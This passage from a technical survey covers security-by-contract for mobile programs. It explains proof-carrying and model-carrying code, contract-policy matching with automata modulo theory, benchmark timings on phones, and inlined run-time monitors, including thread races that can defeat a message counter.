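| Generating the proof, on the PC | 4.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Checking the proof, on the phone | 98 ms | 117 ms |

The check took the phone about a tenth of a second, too short to notice when installing a program. The monitor and proof together made MobileJam about 6% larger and Snake about 8% larger. The phone took longer to check Snake, although Snake is a tenth of the size and has half as many security-relevant calls, so these figures are a poor guide to how checking time grows. Dam and Lundblad prove that it grows at most polynomially with the size of the program, as long as the contract's guards avoid data types that are hard to reason about. They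 don't report how much the monitors slowed the two programs down.

The device has to trust its own proof checker and Java system, but it doesn't have to trust anyone who handled the program. If a proof is invalid, the device rejects it and can still fall back on its own monitor. The method covers only single-threaded programs that don't use reflection. A valid proof doesn't mean that the program works, since a monitor that shut it down at every network call would also satisfy the equation. Such a monitor would cause problems for the developer and the customers but wouldn't compromise security.

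The .NET prototype supported signatures, matching and inlining, but not proofs.

### Monitors that the developer builds in

A developer can also inline a monitor and have a third party certify the result without a proof. Desmet and colleagues suggest this for older programs, because working out an accurate contract for a program that several people wrote years ago may take more effort than inlining a monitor that enforces a contract.

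The certifier can take over part of the work. Desmet and colleagues consider a program that must not use the network and must not write more than 1,000 bytes to disk. If the program contains no network code, the certifier can confirm the first clause by inspection. The number of bytes it writes is harder to determine in advance, so the developer inlines a monitor for the disk limit. The certificate covers both clauses, but only the disk limit adds run-time overhead. This seems the most practical of the S3MS proposals, although the certifier has to know every library method that can reach the network.

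If the device inlined the monitor itself, it would need no evidence, but inlining a large program on a phone takes time. Inlining Snake took 8.6 seconds even on Dam and Lundblad's PC. Rewriting a program can also introduce subtle bugs. A developer who inlines the monitor before shipping can test the same version that customers will run.

The device still needs a signature or a proof to verify that the monitor is present and works. A monitor that enforces the contract can also be stricter than the user wants. Suppose Alpha builds a one-message monitor into Weather, and the operator's service doesn't reply to the first request. Weather tries to send a second request, and the monitor stops it, although Alice would have allowed four more.

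### Model-carrying code

Aktug and Naliuka acknowledge that their framework resembles model-carrying code, an earlier scheme that shipped programs with automata. *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) splits the problem in the same way, requiring the program to stay within its model and the model to stay within the user's policy. It differs from S3MS in where the model comes from and how it makes the program obey the model.

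Their models come from test runs. The developer runs the program on its test suite while a logger records each system call (a request to the operating system) and the place in the program that made it. Each place becomes a state of the automaton, and each call becomes a transition to the next state. The tool also learns the calls' arguments. If the program opens many files in one directory, the tool replaces their names with a common prefix. It also links calls that use the same value. For instance, opening a file returns a number that later write calls use, so the model can show which file the program is writing to.

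Nobody has to write a contract by hand, but a model built from test runs can leave something out even when the developer is honest, because tests rarely exercise everything a program can do. Analysing the source code would avoid these omissions but add call sequences that can never happen, which could make a harmless program fail the match. Sekar and colleagues were also working on source analysis, but it was not mature enough to use.

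Their system therefore doesn't rely on the model being accurate. A module in the user's operating system checks the program's system calls against the automaton and aborts the program at the first deviation. The user needs no evidence from the developer, but the monitoring slows every program, including those that never deviate. In tests on Linux, the slowdown was 2.4% for a tool that analyses web logs, 21% for an instant messenger and 30% for a PDF viewer. Much of the slowdown came from tracing each system call back to its place in the program, and Sekar and colleagues thought tuning could cut the slowdown by half or more.

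When a program deviates from its model, either the developer lied or the tests missed some of its behaviour. The user's machine can't distinguish these cases, so it aborts the program in both. Sekar and colleagues expected this to happen rarely to programs from honest developers, but they didn't measure how often it does.

Enforcing the model instead of the policy has an advantage when somebody attacks an honest program. Sekar and colleagues give the example of a program that adds preview pictures to image files. Any policy that lets it work must let it write to those files. If an attacker takes over the program and makes it delete an image, the policy might not forbid the deletion, but the model probably doesn't include it.

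Massacci and Siahaan object that model-carrying code offers only finite automata, which they consider too simple for practical policies. Their example is a rule that allows connections only to addresses beginning with "https://". There are infinitely many such addresses, so an automaton with a separate transition for each would need infinitely many transitions.

ConSpec's designers are unfair to the 2003 system when they criticise its restriction to equality tests, which applies to matching models with policies and not to what a policy can state. The system's automata have variables that can hold any string or integer, and their transitions can have conditions on arguments. One sample policy keeps a list of the files that a program has created and lets the program delete only those. ConSpec cannot express this policy. However, the verifier that compares models with policies reliably handles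 only tests of whether two values are equal or different. If it cannot decide a condition about a prefix or a numerical limit, it treats the condition as possibly true. This is safe, but it can produce warnings about violations that would never occur. Sekar and colleagues concede that limits on resources don't suit fully automatic verification.

The two approaches can also share techniques. Sekar and colleagues point out that their run-time enforcement would be unnecessary if a signature or proof supported the model. Massacci and Siahaan consider generating tests from contracts, which would need no annotations and would fit easily into the testing that platforms already do. But a program could pass all the tests and still break its contract later.

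### Trust scores for contract providers

A device can also learn from experience which providers write accurate contracts, as Costa, Lazouski and colleagues (2010) propose in *Security-by-Contract-with-Trust for Mobile Devices*. When a program arrives, the device looks at the credentials of whoever supplied the contract. If it trusts the provider enough and the contract matches the policy, it runs the program while monitoring the *contract*. Otherwise it enforces the policy directly. In *Security and Trust*, Martinelli and Matteucci (2011) describe a version in which the trust level measures how well the code has kept to its contract and falls when the code breaks the contract.

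Suppose Weather sends two messages one morning. Alice's policy allows five, so a monitor for the policy would detect no violation. A monitor for the contract would detect that Alpha's declaration was false, and the phone would treat Alpha as less trustworthy from then on. Costa and colleagues suggest that app marketplaces could use this information in their recommendations, so that other customers benefit too.

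How much this protects Alice depends on whether the monitor blocks the offending call or only records the breach. Blocking keeps a program with a matching contract within her policy, even if its provider is a stranger. If the monitor only records the breach, the first customers to receive a false contract suffer the damage. A trust score also does little against a provider that behaves well until it has enough customers, or one that returns under a new name. Like the abort in model-carrying code, the score doesn't distinguish a deliberate lie from a bug.

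Martinelli, Matteucci and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing probabilities in contract-based approaches for mobile application security*, argue that allowing or denying an action is too crude, and add probabilities to both security-by-contract and the trust scheme. Aldini, La Marra and colleagues, in *Ask A(n)Droid to Tell You the Odds*, built a probabilistic version for Android. The simpler form of contract gives the expected probability of each security-relevant action. The developer or a certifier can estimate these probabilities by hand or from many observed runs. The device then checks whether the app's behaviour matches the contract within a tolerance.

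Aldini and colleagues tested their system on real malware and genuine apps, and report that its policies stopped spyware and trojans that send text messages without limiting the genuine apps' critical operations. But a low probability for text messages limits their share of an app's actions, not their number, so an app that performs enough other actions could still send Alice's sixth message.

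## How to check a contract against a policy

Once a device has accepted the evidence for a contract, it still has to match the contract against its policy. Computer scientists call the set of sequences that an automaton accepts its language, L, so the earlier condition C ⊆ P becomes

L(contract) ⊆ L(policy)

This condition is called language inclusion. The device tests it by comparing the two automata rather than listing sequences, because even a small contract usually permits infinitely many.

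### From inclusion to emptiness

Inclusion fails exactly when the contract permits some sequence that the policy forbids. The device therefore looks for such a sequence. It takes the complement of the policy, an automaton that accepts everything the policy forbids, combines it with the contract's automaton, and asks whether the combination accepts anything at all:

L(contract) ⊆ L(policy) ⇔ L(contract) ∩ L(complement of policy) = ∅

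If the intersection is empty, the contract matches. Otherwise, every sequence in it is a violation that the contract leaves open.

Complementing an automaton can take a great deal of computation, but it takes almost none for these policies. Each policy has a single error state, which a run enters when it makes a forbidden call and can never leave. The policies are also deterministic, so each sequence of calls leads to exactly one state, and the forbidden sequences are those that end in the error state. Since the policy accepts in every state except the error state, its complement keeps the same states and transitions but accepts only in the error state.

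With a nondeterministic policy, the same sequence could lead to both the error state and an ordinary state, and this swap would give the wrong answer. Some constructions work for every automaton, but they may need exponentially many states. Massacci and Siahaan therefore limit the inclusion method to deterministic policies. They see little loss in this because a platform's owner should have a clear idea of what to allow. The limit doesn't affect ConSpec, whose policies are deterministic.

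The combined automaton, called the product, tracks the contract and the policy together, so each of its states pairs a contract state with a policy state. If we ignore the daily reset, Weather's contract allows one message and Alice's policy allows five. Both counts start at zero, and the first message moves the product from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A second message would break the contract, so the policy's count never exceeds one and the contract matches the policy. If the contract allowed five messages and the policy one, the second message would lead to (2, error), and two messages in a row would be the counterexample.

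### Formulas on the transitions

The only call in that example was sending a message, and its arguments didn't matter. Checking connections requires looking at the address. A plain finite automaton would need infinitely many transitions to express "only https addresses", which is Massacci and Siahaan's objection to model-carrying code.

Their solution is automata modulo theory, or AMT. An AMT has finitely many states, but each transition carries a formula instead of a single call. One transition with the formula "the call opens a connection, and the protocol of its address is https" covers every https address.

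An AMT is a tuple ⟨E, T, Σ, S, s₀, Δ, F⟩. S is the finite set of states, s₀ the initial state and F the set of accepting states. Δ is the set of transitions, each made up of a state, a formula from the finite set E, and the next state. Σ lists the symbols that the formulas may use, and the theory T defines what those symbols mean, for example that "<" is the usual order on the integers.

Suppose the contract has a transition with formula e_C and the policy has one with formula e_P. The product can take both at once only if some actual call satisfies e_C ∧ e_P. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true under a given theory, checks whether such a call exists. For example, if the contract allows connections over http or https and the policy's error transition covers every protocol except https, a call that connects over http satisfies both formulas.

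How hard the solver has to work depends on the theory:

- To compare protocols, the solver doesn't need to know how to extract a protocol from an address. It treats "protocol" as an unknown function and relies only on the fact that the same address always has the same protocol. This takes polynomial time. The shortcut would not work for prefixes in general, because one address can begin with both "https://" and "https://example.com/".
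- A rule against communicating when the battery is below 30% needs linear arithmetic over the rational numbers, which also takes polynomial time.
- A limit of 500 KB on picture downloads needs linear arithmetic over the integers. This problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases may take exponential time, though the formulas in a typical policy are short enough that this should hardly matter.

A plain automaton could still work if the device first sorted all addresses into a few classes, such as "https" and "everything else". But k conditions can divide the calls into as many as 2ᵏ classes, as Veanes, Ball and colleagues point out in *Symbolic Automata* (2023), which presents a general theory of automata with conditions on their transitions. Three conditions, one each on the protocol, the port and the file size, can give up to eight classes. The classes would also depend on both the contract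 and the policy, so the device would have to work them out again for each new program.

The variables in an AMT's formulas describe only the current call. The formula x < 3, for example, restricts the argument x of this call, and the next call has its own x. Any information carried from one call to the next must be stored in the automaton's states. A formula can therefore let one transition cover infinitely many addresses, but a counter still needs a separate state for each value.

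### The address book, worked by hand

In one of Massacci and Siahaan's test pairs, the program opens no connections under the contract after it has opened the phone's address book. The policy allows only https connections after that point. The contract is stricter than the policy, so it should match.

Here *book* stands for the call that opens the address book and *connect* for the call that opens a connection. We assume that these are the only security-relevant calls. The contract has three states: c₀ before the program opens the address book, c₁ afterwards, and an error state. The policy has corresponding states p₀ and p₁ and its own error state.

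| | Contract | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before *book* | *connect*: stay in c₀ | *connect*: stay in p₀ |
| | *book*: go to c₁ | *book*: go to p₁ |
| After *book* | *book*: stay in c₁ | *book*: stay in p₁ |
| | *connect*: error | *connect* with https: stay in p₁ |
| | | *connect* without https: error |

The comparison can leave out the contract's error transition, because a program that keeps to its contract never takes it. This leaves seven combinations to test:

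| Pair | Contract's formula | Policy's formula | Can one call satisfy both? | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c₀, p₀) | *connect* | *connect* | yes | (c₀, p₀) |
| (c₀, p₀) | *connect* | *book* | no | – |
| (c₀, p₀) | *book* | *connect* | no | – |
| (c₀, p₀) | *book* | *book* | yes | (c₁, p₁) |
| (c₁, p₁) | *book* | *book* | yes | (c₁, p₁) |
| (c₁, p₁) | *book* | *connect* with https | no | – |
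| (c₁, p₁) | *book* | *connect* without https | no | – |

Only the last combination could take the policy to its error state, and it is impossible because no call opens both the address book and a connection. The product reaches only (c₀, p₀) and (c₁, p₁), so the contract matches the policy.

Now swap the two, so that the contract allows https connections after the address book and the policy allows none. The first call, *book*, takes both automata to their second state. There the contract has a transition for *connect* with https, and the policy has an error transition for *connect* with any address. A single call can satisfy both formulas, so the match fails with this trace:

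1. The program opens the address book.
2. It opens a connection to https://www.example.com.

The contract permits both calls, and the policy forbids the second.

### Searching the pairs

In a larger example, building the whole product before searching it could take more memory than a phone has. The software libraries for handling such automata symbolically were also too heavy for phones. Massacci and Siahaan instead build the product "on the fly", creating each pair only when the search reaches it. They adapted the method from model checkers, tools that test whether a system's automaton satisfies a specification.

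The search starts at the pair of initial states. It combines each of the contract's transitions with each of the policy's and uses the solver to check whether one call can satisfy both formulas. If so, the search moves to the pair of states those transitions lead to, unless it has already visited that pair. When it has tried every combination at one pair, it goes back to the previous one. The search can stop as soon as it finds a violation, but it has to cover every reachable pair before it can conclude that the contract matches.

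The search can find two kinds of failure. In a *policy violation*, the contract permits a call the policy forbids, as in the swapped address-book example. In an *availability violation*, the contract permits a run that goes on forever without doing something the policy requires.

Massacci and Siahaan's example of such a requirement is that an application should use every permission it requests. Suppose an application requests permission to send text messages, and its contract permits an endless run that only reads the address book. No call in this run is forbidden, but the application never sends the required message. To find such runs, the algorithm starts a second search from a suspicious pair and looks for a loop back to it, which the application could repeat forever.

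This is why AMTs extend Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. ConSpec policies don't need this, because they express only safety properties and any violation leads to the error state. Contracts that set upper limits are also poorly suited to rules about availability. A contract that allows at most one message a day also allows none, so it can't guarantee that a message will be sent.

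### Simulation as a game

The alternative to inclusion is simulation, which Massacci and Siahaan describe as a game between two players, Contract and Policy. In each round, Contract chooses one of its transitions, with formula e_C. Policy must answer with a transition whose formula e_P covers every call that satisfies e_C, meaning that e_C → e_P is valid. A player who cannot move loses. If the game goes on forever, Policy loses when Contract's run is acceptable under the contract but Policy's run is not acceptable under the policy, for instance because it is stuck in the error state. The contract matches the policy if Policy has a strategy that always wins.

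In the address-book game, Contract can open any connections before *book*, and Policy can copy each move. After *book*, the only move the contract allows is *book* again, which Policy can also copy, so Policy wins. If we swap the contract and the policy, Contract plays *book* and then *connect* with https. Policy's only answer leads to its error state, so Contract wins.

Simulation does not require the complement of the policy, so the policy may be nondeterministic and the device can keep just the one copy it already needs for monitoring. *A Framework for Contract-Policy Matching Based on Symbolic Simulations* (Greci, Martinelli and Matteucci, 2008) also uses this method and implements it in Java for small devices.

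The disadvantage of simulation is that it sometimes rejects a contract that inclusion accepts, though it never accepts one that inclusion rejects. This can happen when the policy is nondeterministic. Suppose a policy lets a program open the address book and then either connect or send a message. Its automaton has two *book* transitions, one leading to a state that allows only *connect* and the other to a state that allows only messages. Policy has to choose between them as soon as Contract plays *book*, and Contract can then make the move that Policy's choice ruled out. An inclusion check compares whole sequences, so it accepts both continuations.

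Even a deterministic policy can fail the check because of how its formulas are split across transitions. Suppose the contract has one transition for "http or https", while the policy has two transitions between the same two states, one for each protocol. They permit the same calls, but neither of the policy's formulas alone covers the contract's formula, so Policy has no matching move. Massacci and Siahaan avoid this by *normalising* the automata, which means merging all transitions from one state to another into a single transition whose formula joins theirs with "or". They give a theorem that, for normalised automata, the game played with formulas has the same result as the game played with actual calls.

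This theorem seems too strong. Suppose the policy's http and https transitions lead to different harmless states. Normalising leaves the transitions separate, so Policy still has no single answer to "http or https", although it could answer any actual address. The address-book pair has the same problem if Contract may enter its own error state, because the contract's error transition covers *connect* with any address, while the policy sends https addresses to one state and all others to another. Leaving out the contract's error transition solves the problem for this pair. More generally, the device could split each of the contract's transitions along the policy's conditions before the game starts.

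### How the work grows

If the contract has |S_C| states and the policy has |S_P|, their product has on the order of |S_C| × |S_P| states. Massacci and Siahaan treat the solver as a separate subroutine and show that inclusion matching takes time linear in the size of the product, not counting the solver's work. They also show that the problem is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, a low complexity class. However, the search they describe marks every pair of states it visits, so in practice its memory use grows with the number of pairs.

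Their bound for simulation is higher. If |Δ_C| is the number of transitions in the contract, the time grows at most in proportion to

|S_C|² × |S_P|² × |Δ_C|

and the memory in proportion to |S_C| × |S_P| × |Δ_C|. For a deterministic policy, inclusion therefore has the better guarantee.

Inclusion is much harder for Büchi automata in general. It is PSPACE-complete, and Alexaj, Havlena and colleagues (2026), in *Kofola 1.0*, still describe it as one of the most computationally demanding tasks in verification. Their tool uses the same reduction to emptiness and also searches on the fly. Most of its sophisticated techniques are for keeping the complement small. S3MS did not need them because it required deterministic policies with one error state.

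It also helps that contracts and policies consist of separate rules, which the device can match one at a time. Five rules with three states each have 15 states between them, while a single automaton that tracked all five could need 3⁵ = 243. (Checking several programs together raises the same difficulty, and Costa, Merlo and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic security verification of mobile app configurations*, needed a special technique to limit the number of states.)

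Automata become large mainly because of counters. To enforce a limit of n messages, an automaton needs n + 2 states: one for each count from 0 to n, plus the error state. In Massacci and Siahaan's encoding, it has 3n + 4 transitions. Alice's limit of five needs 7 states and 19 transitions, and a limit of 100 needs 102 states and 304 transitions.

Some rules can't be expressed with finitely many states. For example, a policy that allows only strings the program has already seen would require storing them all, and there may be any number of them. Massacci and Siahaan had no solution for this case.

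### Times on a phone and a desktop

Massacci and Siahaan tested the inclusion method on nine pairs of rules, using a desktop PC (3.4 GHz processor) and an HTC P3600 phone (400 MHz processor, 64 MB of RAM) (*Inclusion Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, 2009). They tested the simulation method on the same pairs, using a PC with the same specifications but no phone (*Simulation Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, 2009).

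The table gives times in seconds, averaged over ten runs. The push registry is a Java feature that lets an incoming connection start an application, and record stores are small databases on the phone.

| Contract | Policy | Match? | Inclusion, phone | Inclusion, desktop | Simulation, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes from 100 to 512 | Sizes from 10 to 1,024 | yes | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| At most 512 KB received | At most 1,024 KB received | yes | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
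| No use of the push registry | One connection in the push registry | yes | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No new record stores | No shared record stores | yes | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No connections after the address book | Only https after the address book | yes | 4.1 | 4.7 | not given |
| "2hard" | "2hard" | no | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| http | https | no | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| "3hard" | "3hard" | no | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
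| No text messages | At most 100 text messages | yes | 11.3 | 9.3 | 5.5 or 4.5 |

On the phone, each ordinary rule took between 3.8 and 4.3 seconds to check, and the five that matched took 20.4 seconds in total. Massacci and Siahaan consider this manageable for the user. It is probably acceptable for a check that runs once per installation, but it is far slower than checking a proof, which took about a tenth of a second on Dam and Lundblad's phone.

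Most of this time probably goes into fixed overhead, such as starting the solver, rather than the search. The phone needed about 4 seconds whether it visited 4 transitions or 11. The desktop was usually less than twice as fast as the phone, though its processor had more than eight times the clock speed. It was slower than the phone on the address-book pair, although the report says every pair took longer on the phone. If most of the time is fixed overhead, a device could match a whole policy much faster by starting the solver once for all the policy's rules.

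A rule with a counter takes longer to check as its limit rises. To compare "no text messages" with "at most 100", the phone visited 102 states and 307 transitions in 11.3 seconds. That is about 7 seconds more than an ordinary rule takes, or 0.07 seconds for each message in the limit. On the desktop, comparing "no text messages" with limits of 0, 1, 10 and 100 took 2.4, 2.5, 3.2 and 9.3 seconds, so the growth is close to linear. If it stayed linear, the phone would need over a minute for a limit of 1,000 messages and about two hours for a limit of 100,000.

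Much of this work is avoidable. A program that sends no messages never moves the policy's counter from zero, so the search should need only the first of the 102 states. The prototype apparently reached the others by following runs that break the contract. Massacci and Siahaan describe an optimisation that considers only runs the contract permits. It would help less when the contract also has a high limit, because a program that keeps to the contract can then reach every count up to that limit. With a limit of 100 in both the contract and the policy, the desktop took about 15 seconds. When both count the same call in the same way, the device could just compare the two limits.

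Simulation has lower desktop times than inclusion throughout the table, but the times are not directly comparable. The inclusion tests ran under Linux and the simulation tests under Windows XP, and the first desktop version of the inclusion matcher was written in Java, while the simulation matcher was a .NET program. The simulation report also gives two different times for the 100-message counter, 5.5 seconds in one table and 4.5 in another, and omits the address-book pair from its results.

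The tests were also small. Massacci and Siahaan describe the counter as an artificial problem and the other eight pairs as real policies, but none of those eight involved an automaton with more than three states and nine transitions. The rules cover several things that earlier studies found users cared about, such as paid services, network connections and private data, but each contract is a single rule rather than the complete contract of a real application. The inclusion report compares six ways of organising the calls to the solver and finds almost no difference between them, because the problems were too easy. The results show that a phone from that period could match simple rules in a few seconds each, but they give little idea of how long a full contract would take.

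### What a failed match means

A failed match means that the contract permits at least one sequence that the policy forbids. The contract may be too vague to rule out a sequence that the program cannot produce, as with HappyBirthday, whose contract could not rule out a sixth message.

The counterexample can help the developer find out. Suppose a program downloads a map over https, then opens the address book, and never connects again. Its developer has declared that it opens only https connections after opening the address book. The declaration is true, but it fails against a policy that forbids all such connections. The trace from the swapped example shows the developer which sequence caused the failure. Since the program never produces that sequence, the developer can tighten the contract to "no connections after the address book" and ship new evidence for it, and the same code then matches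 the policy.

A contract can also be vague because it omits a rule. A contract with no rule for connections permits all of them, so it fails against any policy that restricts connections, even if the program contains no network code.

The contract and the policy may also use different scopes. A contract that allows one message per run does not satisfy a policy that allows five messages across all runs, despite its lower limit, because six runs could send six messages. To satisfy the policy, the developer would have to declare a limit across all runs, which the program may not have.

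The simulation game can reject a contract even when the policy allows all of its sequences, so a rejected contract might not need changing. If the policy is deterministic, the device can check inclusion before treating the match as failed.

When a program comes without a contract, Massacci and Siahaan suggest that the device could analyse the program's code and work out an approximate contract, looking only at the calls that the device's policy mentions. If that contract matched the policy, the program could run without a monitor. Whether this would be practical depends on how quickly a phone could do the analysis, which they left for future work.

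## How to enforce the policy when the check fails

Programs without a contract, and those like HappyBirthday whose contract does not match the policy, have to run under a monitor. The S3MS partners built some monitors by rewriting the program and others by changing the Java platform that runs it.

### Rewriting a call

An inliner is a tool that rewrites a program's compiled code, so it does not need the source code or the developer's help. In the procedure that Aktug and colleagues describe for Java, the inliner first adds a class called SecState, with one static field for each security state variable. Static fields belong to the class rather than to any object, so the whole program shares one copy of each. The inliner chooses a class name that the program does not already use, so none of the program's own instructions refer to these fields.

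Next, the inliner translates each clause of the policy, with its guards and updates, into a block of bytecode that exits the program if no guard holds. It then finds each call in the program to a method in the policy and inserts the relevant blocks around that call.

The pseudocode below shows the result for a call to Socket.Send under the 1,000-byte policy. It includes the EXCEPTIONAL clause suggested earlier for failed transmissions.

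```
// Original call
sent = socket.Send(data);

// The same call after inlining
s = socket;
a = data;

if (a == null)                                   { }
else if (SecState.bytesSent + a.Length <= 1000)  { }
else                                             { exit the program; }

try {
  r = s.Send(a);
} catch (any exception e) {
  if (a != null) { SecState.bytesSent = SecState.bytesSent + a.Length; }
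  throw e;
}

SecState.bytesSent = SecState.bytesSent + r;
sent = r;
```

The 55-byte array from the earlier example fails both conditions, so the program exits before Send runs.

Java keeps a call's arguments on a stack, and the call removes them. The inserted code therefore saves copies, s and a, in spare local variables so that the AFTER and EXCEPTIONAL blocks can still read them after the call.

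The inliner's exception handler has to run before any of the programmer's handlers. Otherwise the program could catch the exception and carry on before the monitor had counted the failed transmission. The inliner therefore puts its handler first in the list of handlers for that call. After updating the count, this handler rethrows the exception, and the inliner redirects the programmer's handlers to cover this second throw. The rest of the program then receives the same exception as it would without the monitor.

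The same instruction can call different methods depending on the object's class, so the inserted code checks the class at run time. It applies a clause only if the call will reach the method that the clause names.

Other inliners place their code differently. Naccio, one of the earliest, replaces each sensitive call with a call to a new method that contains the checks and the original call. Vanoverberghe and Piessens put the whole policy into one component and insert only calls to that component. The .NET prototype is similar.

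### Ending the program or cancelling the call

When no guard holds, the monitor Aktug and Naliuka describe terminates the program. Alice loses anything HappyBirthday had not saved, and she may never learn who the sixth friend was. But termination is easy to reason about, because the program does nothing after the violation.

The monitor in the .NET prototype cancels the forbidden call and lets the program continue. HappyBirthday can still display the remaining birthdays, and Alice can phone the sixth friend herself. How well this works depends on how the program handles a message that fails to send. A badly written program may record the greeting as sent or keep retrying forever instead of reporting the failure. Desmet and colleagues do not specify what the program receives in place of the call's result.

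Cancelling also lets a malicious program find the limit by trial and error and then keep doing whatever the policy still allows. This does not weaken the policy, because the monitor still checks every later call. Cancelling seems better for limits on messages or data, which legitimate programs will sometimes reach, and termination for rules that no legitimate program would break.

### Keeping the decision outside the program

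In the .NET prototype, the inliner inserts only an "execution monitor", a few instructions around each restricted call. The policy itself is in a separate library, the "policy decision point". When HappyBirthday tries to send a message, the monitor works as follows:

1. The execution monitor passes the call to the policy decision point.
2. The decision point gets the current message count from a policy state service. If the policy depends on the condition of the device, it also queries a system information service.
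3. The decision point evaluates the guards and updates the count.
4. The call goes ahead, or the monitor cancels it.

The policy writer's tool compiles the policy into executable code before sending it to the device, so the decision point does not have to interpret ConSpec text at run time.

A separate state service suits policies with a wide scope. A static field disappears when the program ends, so a Multisession count must be stored elsewhere, and a Global count must be available to every program on the device. The separation should also make some policy changes easier. If Alice lowers her limit from five messages to four, the device can replace the decision point's code without changing HappyBirthday. A rule about a method that the old policy did not mention would still require rewriting the program, because the inliner inserted nothing around calls to that method.

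Dam and colleagues describe three advantages of full inlining in their 2010 paper. It avoids the overhead of passing messages between components, gives the monitor direct access to everything it needs for a decision, and keeps the extra code that the device must trust within the program.

Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues left the program unchanged and modified the Java Micro Edition runtime, the software that runs Java programs on the phone, to intercept each security-relevant action. The runtime queries a decision point like the one in the .NET prototype, then either performs the action or returns an error to the program. One service stores the policy's variables according to their scope. Another supplies the battery state, processor load, and the date and time, which a monitor needs to enforce Alice's *daily* limit. The prototype ran on an HTC Universal smartphone under Openmoko Linux.

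This design does not alter the program, so any signature on the code remains valid and the device cannot introduce a bug by rewriting it. It also avoids the risk that an inliner will miss an unusual call. However, it requires replacing the Java runtime on every phone, which usually only a manufacturer or an operator can do. Inlining does not need their cooperation, so it is more practical for anyone who does not control the platform.

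### Proving the monitor correct

To prove that an inlined monitor enforces its policy, Aktug and colleagues start with an ideal monitor outside the program. They run the program alongside the policy's automaton and call this a co-execution. At each step, either the program executes an instruction or the automaton makes a transition. The automaton must make the transition for a security-relevant call immediately before the call, and the one for a return immediately after the return. If the automaton has no transition for a call, the call cannot take place.

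They prove that the co-executions, with the automaton's steps removed, are exactly the runs of the program that obey the policy:

{w↓1 | w is a co-execution of T and A} = {E ∈ runs(T) | trace(E) ∈ L(A)}

T is the program and A is the automaton. w↓1 is the co-execution w without the automaton's steps, and trace(E) is the sequence of security-relevant actions in the run E. The equation means that the ideal monitor stops every violation and allows every acceptable run.

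The proof then connects this ideal monitor to the code that the inliner inserts. It uses the same invariant that a phone checks with its ghost monitor, namely that the fields of SecState agree with the automaton's state at every call and at the start and end of every method. Under the byte policy, for example, the inserted code and the automaton apply the same guards, and each adds the number of bytes that Send returns, so the two counts stay equal.

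It follows that every inlined program obeys the policy, but not that it still does what its user wants. Aktug and Naliuka had suggested proving full equivalence, meaning that the inlined program and the co-execution of the original can match each other step by step. Aktug and colleagues do not prove this, and they leave to future work a proof that an inlined program behaves exactly like the original up to the first violation.

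Dam and colleagues separate the requirements into three properties. They use "trace" to mean the sequence of a program's calls to the platform and the returns from those calls.

- An inliner is *secure* if every trace of the inlined program obeys the policy.
- It is *conservative* if every trace of the inlined program is also a trace of the original, so that inlining adds no new behaviour.
- It is *transparent* if every trace of the original that obeys the policy is still possible after inlining.

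An inliner that made every program exit immediately would be secure and conservative, but not transparent. Researchers have proved several inliners correct for single-threaded programs, but this is harder to do for multithreaded ones.

### Two threads and one counter

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others. A messaging program might use one thread to send texts and another to respond to the keypad. If two threads can send messages, they can defeat a simple monitor. Suppose a program has already sent four of the five messages that Alice allows:

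| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests the guard: 4 < 5 | | 4 |
| 2 | | Tests the guard: 4 < 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Sends a message | | 4 |
| 4 | | Sends a message | 4 |
| 5 | Adds one to the count | | 5 |
| 6 | | Adds one to the count | 6 |

Both threads pass the guard before either updates the counter, so the program sends six messages.

The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The inliner in the 2010 paper by Dam and colleagues takes a lock before it tests the guards and holds it until the call returns and the monitor updates the count. Thread 2 then has to wait at step 2, and the count is five by the time it tests the guard. Dam and colleagues prove that this inliner is secure and conservative, even for a malicious program that mishandles its own threads.

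A lock held during a call can make the program hang. Dam and colleagues give the example of a platform method that returns only when two threads have both called it. If the policy mentions this method, the first thread takes the lock, enters the method and waits for the second. The second thread waits for the lock, so neither can continue. Slow calls cause a milder problem. If a monitored method waits for an incoming connection, no other thread can make a monitored call until somebody connects.

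A conservative inliner may still make a program hang, since a program that hangs has not done anything new. Dam and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, *strong conservativity*, which rules out new deadlocks and unexplained exits. Every complete run of the inlined program must have the same trace as a complete run of the original, either in full or cut off at the point where it would break the policy.

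Their inliner has this property provided that no security-relevant method blocks while waiting for another thread and the Java virtual machine never throws an internal error. Java permits such errors at any moment, for instance when the machine runs out of memory while compiling code. If an error made the program jump out of an inserted block halfway through, the count could be wrong from then on. The inliner guards against this by ending the program, which is secure but stops it where the original might have continued.

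Locks can also remove acceptable behaviour in a less obvious way. In another example from the paper, two variables, x and y, start at zero. Thread 1 sets x to 1, makes a monitored call, and then sets y to 1. Thread 2 reads y, makes a monitored call, and then reads x. If it read y = 1 and x = 0, it makes one more call.

The original program can make this extra call, even though its instructions set x to 1 before they set y to 1. When threads share variables without synchronising, Java lets the compiler and the processor reorder reads and writes to save time. The inserted locks prevent reads and writes from moving past the monitored calls, so the inlined program never makes the extra call. The inliner is therefore not transparent, because it has removed a run that the policy allows.

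Losing that run is unlikely to matter much, since a program that depends on such reordering is probably faulty. For programs that synchronise their threads properly, Dam and colleagues prove a weaker form of transparency, which treats two traces as the same if they differ only in the delay between each call and its return. The result still requires methods that do not block, and it covers only policies that ignore these differences in timing.

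### Which policies inlining can enforce

The inserted code can instead release the lock just before the call and take it again afterwards. Erlingsson's inliner for PSLang does this. Other threads then don't have to wait for a slow transmission, but the monitor's record can lag behind what the program has done.

Suppose a program has sent 950 bytes under the byte policy, and thread 1 sends 50 more. Thread 1's call returns, but before it can take the lock and update the count, thread 2 tests the guard for another 50 bytes. The count is still 950, so thread 2 passes, and the program sends 1,050 bytes in total.

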